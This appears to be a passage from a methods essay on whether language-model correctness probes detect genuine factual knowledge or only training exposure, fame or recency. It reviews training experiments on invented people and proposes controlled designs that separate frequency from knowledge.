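Regressing exact corpus counts out of the reported confidence removes all of its predictive signal, and the AUROC falls to 0.50. Regressing out page views, a less accurate control, removes only part of the signal. A more accurate control therefore makes the model's self-monitoring look less valuable. The reported confidence doesn't reflect whether the model has learned a particular fact, but it would be wrong to conclude that it reflects only features of the question.

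In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of questions about people, one set after another, with a meaningless string in place of each name. Linear probes could tell strings in the first set from strings in the last with about 90% accuracy on strings the probes had not seen. When the researchers trained on one set for 15 passes instead of 5, that set's average hidden state moved further along the direction that separates early sets from late ones, so the direction partly reflects the amount of training.

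A model that had learned two sets in sequence was then trained to identify which set a string came from, and it did so correctly for about 80% of new strings. The researchers don't claim that models use this information when answering ordinary questions.

### Two models with the same exposure

If two models trained on the same corpus in different random orders, every subject would appear equally often in both models' training data, but the models could know different facts. *LMEnt* (2025) compared checkpoints 20,000 training steps apart and found that models keep learning and forgetting facts throughout pretraining. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) found that during continued training on new documents, models often learn facts about frequently mentioned entities and then forget them.

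The comparison uses the questions that only one of the two models, A or B, gets right. Because the orders are random, the questions that only A gets right should be about as famous and as difficult, on average, as those that only B gets right. A probe that reads only fame and difficulty from A's hidden states would therefore separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.50. A higher score would mean that the probe reads something specific to A. The design resembles the identical-twin studies that Rohrer describes, which control for genes and family background without measuring either.

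Even then, the probe might be detecting recency rather than knowledge. Model A may know these facts because they appeared late in its training, and *Fresh in memory* shows that a probe can detect how recently a model was trained on something. This may matter less when the training text is well shuffled. In that paper, probe accuracy fell from above 90% to about 63% after 30 more passes over all six datasets mixed together.

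### A famous fact the model never learned

A model can be trained on thousands of texts about a subject without learning a particular fact about it. A probe that tracks exposure gives a question about that fact a high score, while one that tracks knowledge gives it a low score. Regressing out exposure helps distinguish the two probes in this case. In the invented example, the probe that tracks knowledge averages 0.68 on famous subjects, so a score of 0 becomes a residual of −0.68. The probe that tracks only fame has a residual of 0 on every question about a famous subject.

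Training experiments give reasons to expect such cases. *Facts in Stats* (2025) concludes that a model needs to see a fact in varied contexts, not just repeated in a single template. In *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues trained small models on biographies of invented people. The models soon learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall, but then their performance plateaued for a long time. During the plateau they knew almost nothing about any individual, despite reading about the same people repeatedly. The plateau lasted longer when there were more people.

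The plateau would be a good time to test a probe because the model has almost no individual facts to recall at that stage. If some people appeared in the training data more often than others, and a probe could tell the frequent ones from the rare ones during the plateau, it would be detecting exposure.

### Changing exposure instead of regressing it out

A researcher can also set exposure directly by randomly assigning how often each subject appears in the training text. This prevents any property of a subject from influencing its frequency.

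Tong, Bai and colleagues came close to this in *When the Wrong Key Wins* (September 2026). They invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three models of about 3 billion parameters, updating mainly the last four layers. Every person appeared in 40 sentences. The number of sentences linking a person to one institution varied from 2 to 28, while the number linking them to a second was always 2. The two institutions were swapped for the other person in the pair.

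The test prompt gave short biographies of two people and asked which one fitted a description. Both biographies mentioned the same institution, so it couldn't help identify the right person. Tong and colleagues measured how much more the model favoured the wrong person when the institution was that person's frequent one than when it was the right person's. They scored each name by its average log-probability per token. The table shows averages over three training runs.

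| Sentences with the frequent institution | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Ministral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.028 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| 15 | 0.131 | 0.014 | 0.095 |
| 28 | 0.232 | 0.064 | 0.564 |

The shift grew with frequency in all nine combinations of model and training run, although it stayed small for Llama. This is good evidence that the frequency of an association can cause a model to prefer one answer. But the experiment didn't use a hidden-state probe or measure how often the models answered correctly. Every person had 40 sentences in total, so fame didn't vary. The prompt also supplied the biographies, so the models didn't have to recall them.

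To test a probe, researchers would need to ask the model about the invented people without supplying any biographies, grade its answers and save its hidden states. They should train the probe on ordinary questions beforehand and leave it unchanged, because a new probe trained on the invented people could learn to detect knowledge even if the original one detected only fame.

Varying exposure alone wouldn't be enough. More exposure should raise the probe's score whether the probe reads exposure directly or reads the knowledge that exposure produces. Controlling for the model's measured knowledge doesn't fully solve this, because, as Rohrer notes, random assignment of a cause doesn't protect the link between a mediator and the outcome from confounding. The researchers would have to change knowledge separately, for example by varying how the training text words the fact:

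| 40 sentences about an invented person | Probe reads mentions of the person | Probe reads repetitions of the fact | Probe reads knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None states the fact | High | Low | Low |
| 30 state it in one fixed wording | High | High | Low |
| 30 state it in varied wordings | High | High | High |

The last column assumes that the model learns the fact only from varied wordings, which the researchers could check by asking about it in new words. Another option is to change the numerical precision used in training. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026) found that training in a 4-bit number format reduced final recall by 0.11 to 0.12 for facts seen two to four times, but made almost no difference for facts seen 32 times or more.

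Much of what such a test needs already exists. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted 2,048 invented facts into pretraining text, controlled exactly how often each appeared, and tested knowledge of them with separate multiple-choice questions. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) adjusted how often facts appeared during pretraining to keep a measure of the model's knowledge near a target. Researchers could adapt that method to give a model similar knowledge of two facts after different amounts of exposure.

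Placing the invented facts in pretraining would also avoid a weakness of continued training, where all the text about the invented people is recent. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a direction that runs from strings that were never in the training data to those that appeared in it most recently, so a probe that appears to track frequency could be tracking recency. Spreading the sentences evenly through pretraining would make the invented people more like the real subjects that correctness probes are usually used on.
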